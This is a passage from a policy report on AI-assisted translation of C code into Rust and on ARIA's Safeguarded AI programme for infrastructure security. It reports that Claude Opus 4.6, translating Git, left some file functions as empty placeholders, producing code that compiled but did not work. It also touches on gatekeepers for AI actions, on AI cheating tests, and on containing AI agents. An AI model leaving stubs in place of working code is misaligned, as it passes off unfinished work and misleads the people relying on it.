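The best recent evidence comes from Intel, a TRACTOR contractor. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that translates a program piece by piece. Ordinary software selects each piece and the surrounding code the language model needs to see. The model translates the piece, the Rust compiler rejects anything unsafe, and the tool runs the available tests on a mix of old and new code before moving on.

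MIT Lincoln Laboratory supplied 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen because they use memory in awkward ways. The table shows how many passed all their tests after translation.

| Model | Without test results during translation | With test results during translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

These are good results for small programs, though some projects have only one test. Arvinte and Cornelius also had Claude Opus 4.6 translate a much larger program, a command-line version of the code-management tool Git, without using its tests. The model turned about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of safe Rust, which compiled but didn't work properly. The help command ran, but another command crashed immediately, and the model had left some file functions as empty placeholders.

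Repairs took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 of computing. Afterwards, the program ran an official benchmark script without crashing, and the previously broken command gave exactly the right output on one large test. This is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that the whole program behaves like the original.

Most of the Great Refactor's $100 million budget would go on confirming that translations are right and getting people to use them. Translating 112,000 lines in about 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each costs $2,530, or 2.3 cents a line, so 100 million lines would cost about $2.3 million. At eight hours for every 112,000 lines, the repairs would take about 7,100 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. Translation and repairs would therefore use only a small part of the budget, which fits Bradley and Sastry's claim that human review has become the bottleneck.

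AI can write some of the missing tests. Intel had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and had the model write tests for 68 of the C libraries. The tests ran an average of 88% of the branches in each library, at an average cost of $13.20, and were as useful as the experts' tests when the team used them to guide translation. But the libraries were all small, and Arvinte and Cornelius say that scaling up to millions of lines will need careful design.

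#### The limits for infrastructure

Rewriting code in Rust helps least with the machines that infrastructure operators worry about most. Code that controls hardware directly, such as the program in a pump controller, can't be written entirely in safe Rust, and some small devices can't run the standard Rust tools at all. Arvinte and Cornelius list this as an open problem and suggest memory protection in the hardware as a second layer, but new hardware is little help to a plant that keeps its controllers for decades.

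Bradley and Sastry acknowledge other limits. Attackers will move to methods that don't need memory errors, such as deceiving staff. Infrastructure often runs old software because operators fear disturbing a stable system. Maintainers may not know Rust, and many already struggle to review the AI-written reports they receive, so they might not welcome an entire rewritten library.

Companies have also started rewriting code without public money. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* reports that Galen Hunt, a Microsoft engineer, advertised a job in December 2025 with the aim of removing all C and C++ from the company by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The advertisement doesn't show that anyone has reached that speed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a finished rewrite, in which the developers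 of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, used AI to move it to Rust after years of memory leaks and crashes. Under IFP's rule, code like this needs no subsidy. The case for public money is strongest for small libraries that thousands of companies use but none maintains.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI began as a plan to make advanced AI itself safer. The original thesis, published in early 2024, proposed deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that would allow an AI's actions only if they came with evidence that they met agreed safety requirements. ARIA would demonstrate the idea in fields such as energy and clinical trials to build international consensus for it.

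ARIA changed part of its Safeguarded AI programme because AI progressed faster than expected. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had been about to award £18 million to a non-profit that would develop specialised AI for writing proofs. He now expected general models to acquire most of those skills by themselves, so ARIA cancelled the funding competition and spent the money on tools that any model could use.

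Two political assumptions had also failed or weakened. ARIA had thought that developers might not release high-risk models openly, but *Safeguarded AI* now describes that hypothesis as false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She has moved the programme towards "societal resilience", starting with cyber security. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the earlier ones are continuing, including one on medicine supply chains for which the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

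#### What a proof adds

Dalrymple's leading example is a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to connect their sites with dedicated wires, but many now use the public internet. A firewall at each end would let through only messages from the right partner.

A tester can try only some of the messages that might arrive. If a firewall's decision depends on 64 bits of a message, there are about 18 billion billion possible combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what the program must do and prove that it does so for every input. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

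People have been able to write proofs about programs for years, but the effort has risen steeply with the size of the program. ARIA is betting that AI agents can write the proofs, because a proof checker will reject the bad ones. It also expects the tools to help train better models, since a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests.

The proof guarantees only that the firewall meets the specification the engineers wrote. If the specification allows anyone with the correct password, a verified firewall would admit an attacker who knows the factory password, and the proof would still be valid. A specification that allows only one device, identified by its secret key, would keep strangers from reaching the controller's login page, which would have been valuable in Minnesota. Ammann recognises that human attention has to shift to the specifications, and part of the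 programme is meant to help people write and question them. A firewall also doesn't protect a modem that the utility has forgotten.

#### Where the programme stands

ARIA has £59 million for the whole programme, which is due to end in late 2027. The funding for tools is fully committed. In its *Funding opportunities*, ARIA describes a £20 million cyber security call that it opened for three to six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks what they build. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the programme's staff say that protecting critical infrastructure is "top of mind".

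By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cyber security projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards of the smallest advertised size would use up the whole £20 million, so some awards are probably smaller or ARIA has found more money. In December it was still taking applications in quarterly batches.

The eight projects have not published any results yet, and the programme has about a year left. Eight-week sprints should show quickly whether AI can write proofs for real products, but getting a verified component into a power company's equipment could easily take longer than the remaining year. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. She also lists an uncertainty that most cyber agencies don't mention, which is whether frontier models will remain reliable and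 steerable, perhaps until 2030. How much the approach gains from AI depends on this.

### The case for each approach

Officials start from their duties. CISA has to protect civilian federal networks whatever an AI model may be able to do in 2028, and an operator under attack needs help that week. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. They could not wait until 2030 for a perfect rewrite of the software.

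Agencies can also point to results from two pilots, which British ministers said in October had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities in government systems. Government spending follows a similar order of priorities. The October package included £130 million for AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*), more than six times the size of ARIA's cyber security call. It also included £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to track biological threats. The spending is partly meant to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology, a goal missing from Forethought's list. A minister said Britain couldn't "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

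An official could fairly object that the safety community chooses projects by how bad the worst case would be and how neglected the work is, and that neither criterion helps a town's engineer decide what to do this week. IFP also has no duty to deliver anything, whereas an agency that misses a deadline may have to explain itself to Congress.

Safety authors reply that agencies plan for outdated models. In early 2025, the Federation of American Scientists similarly warned that traditional bureaucratic processes risked leaving federal work on AI security "perpetually behind the curve". CISA's pilot supports the criticism, because little of what it found about AI's abilities still applied by 2026. IFP adds that no law of economics or computer science makes defence improve as fast as attack, so waiting for the market is risky.

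The safety community's plans also date quickly. Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor, expected rapid progress in AI and wrote a programme around it, but still had to abandon an £18 million competition less than two years later. The clearest difference from officials was how fast he could change course. He said he hadn't realised that stopping was possible until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's chief executive agreed in the call that followed. CISA can't drop a task that a president has ordered it to do, even if AI models have advanced since the order.
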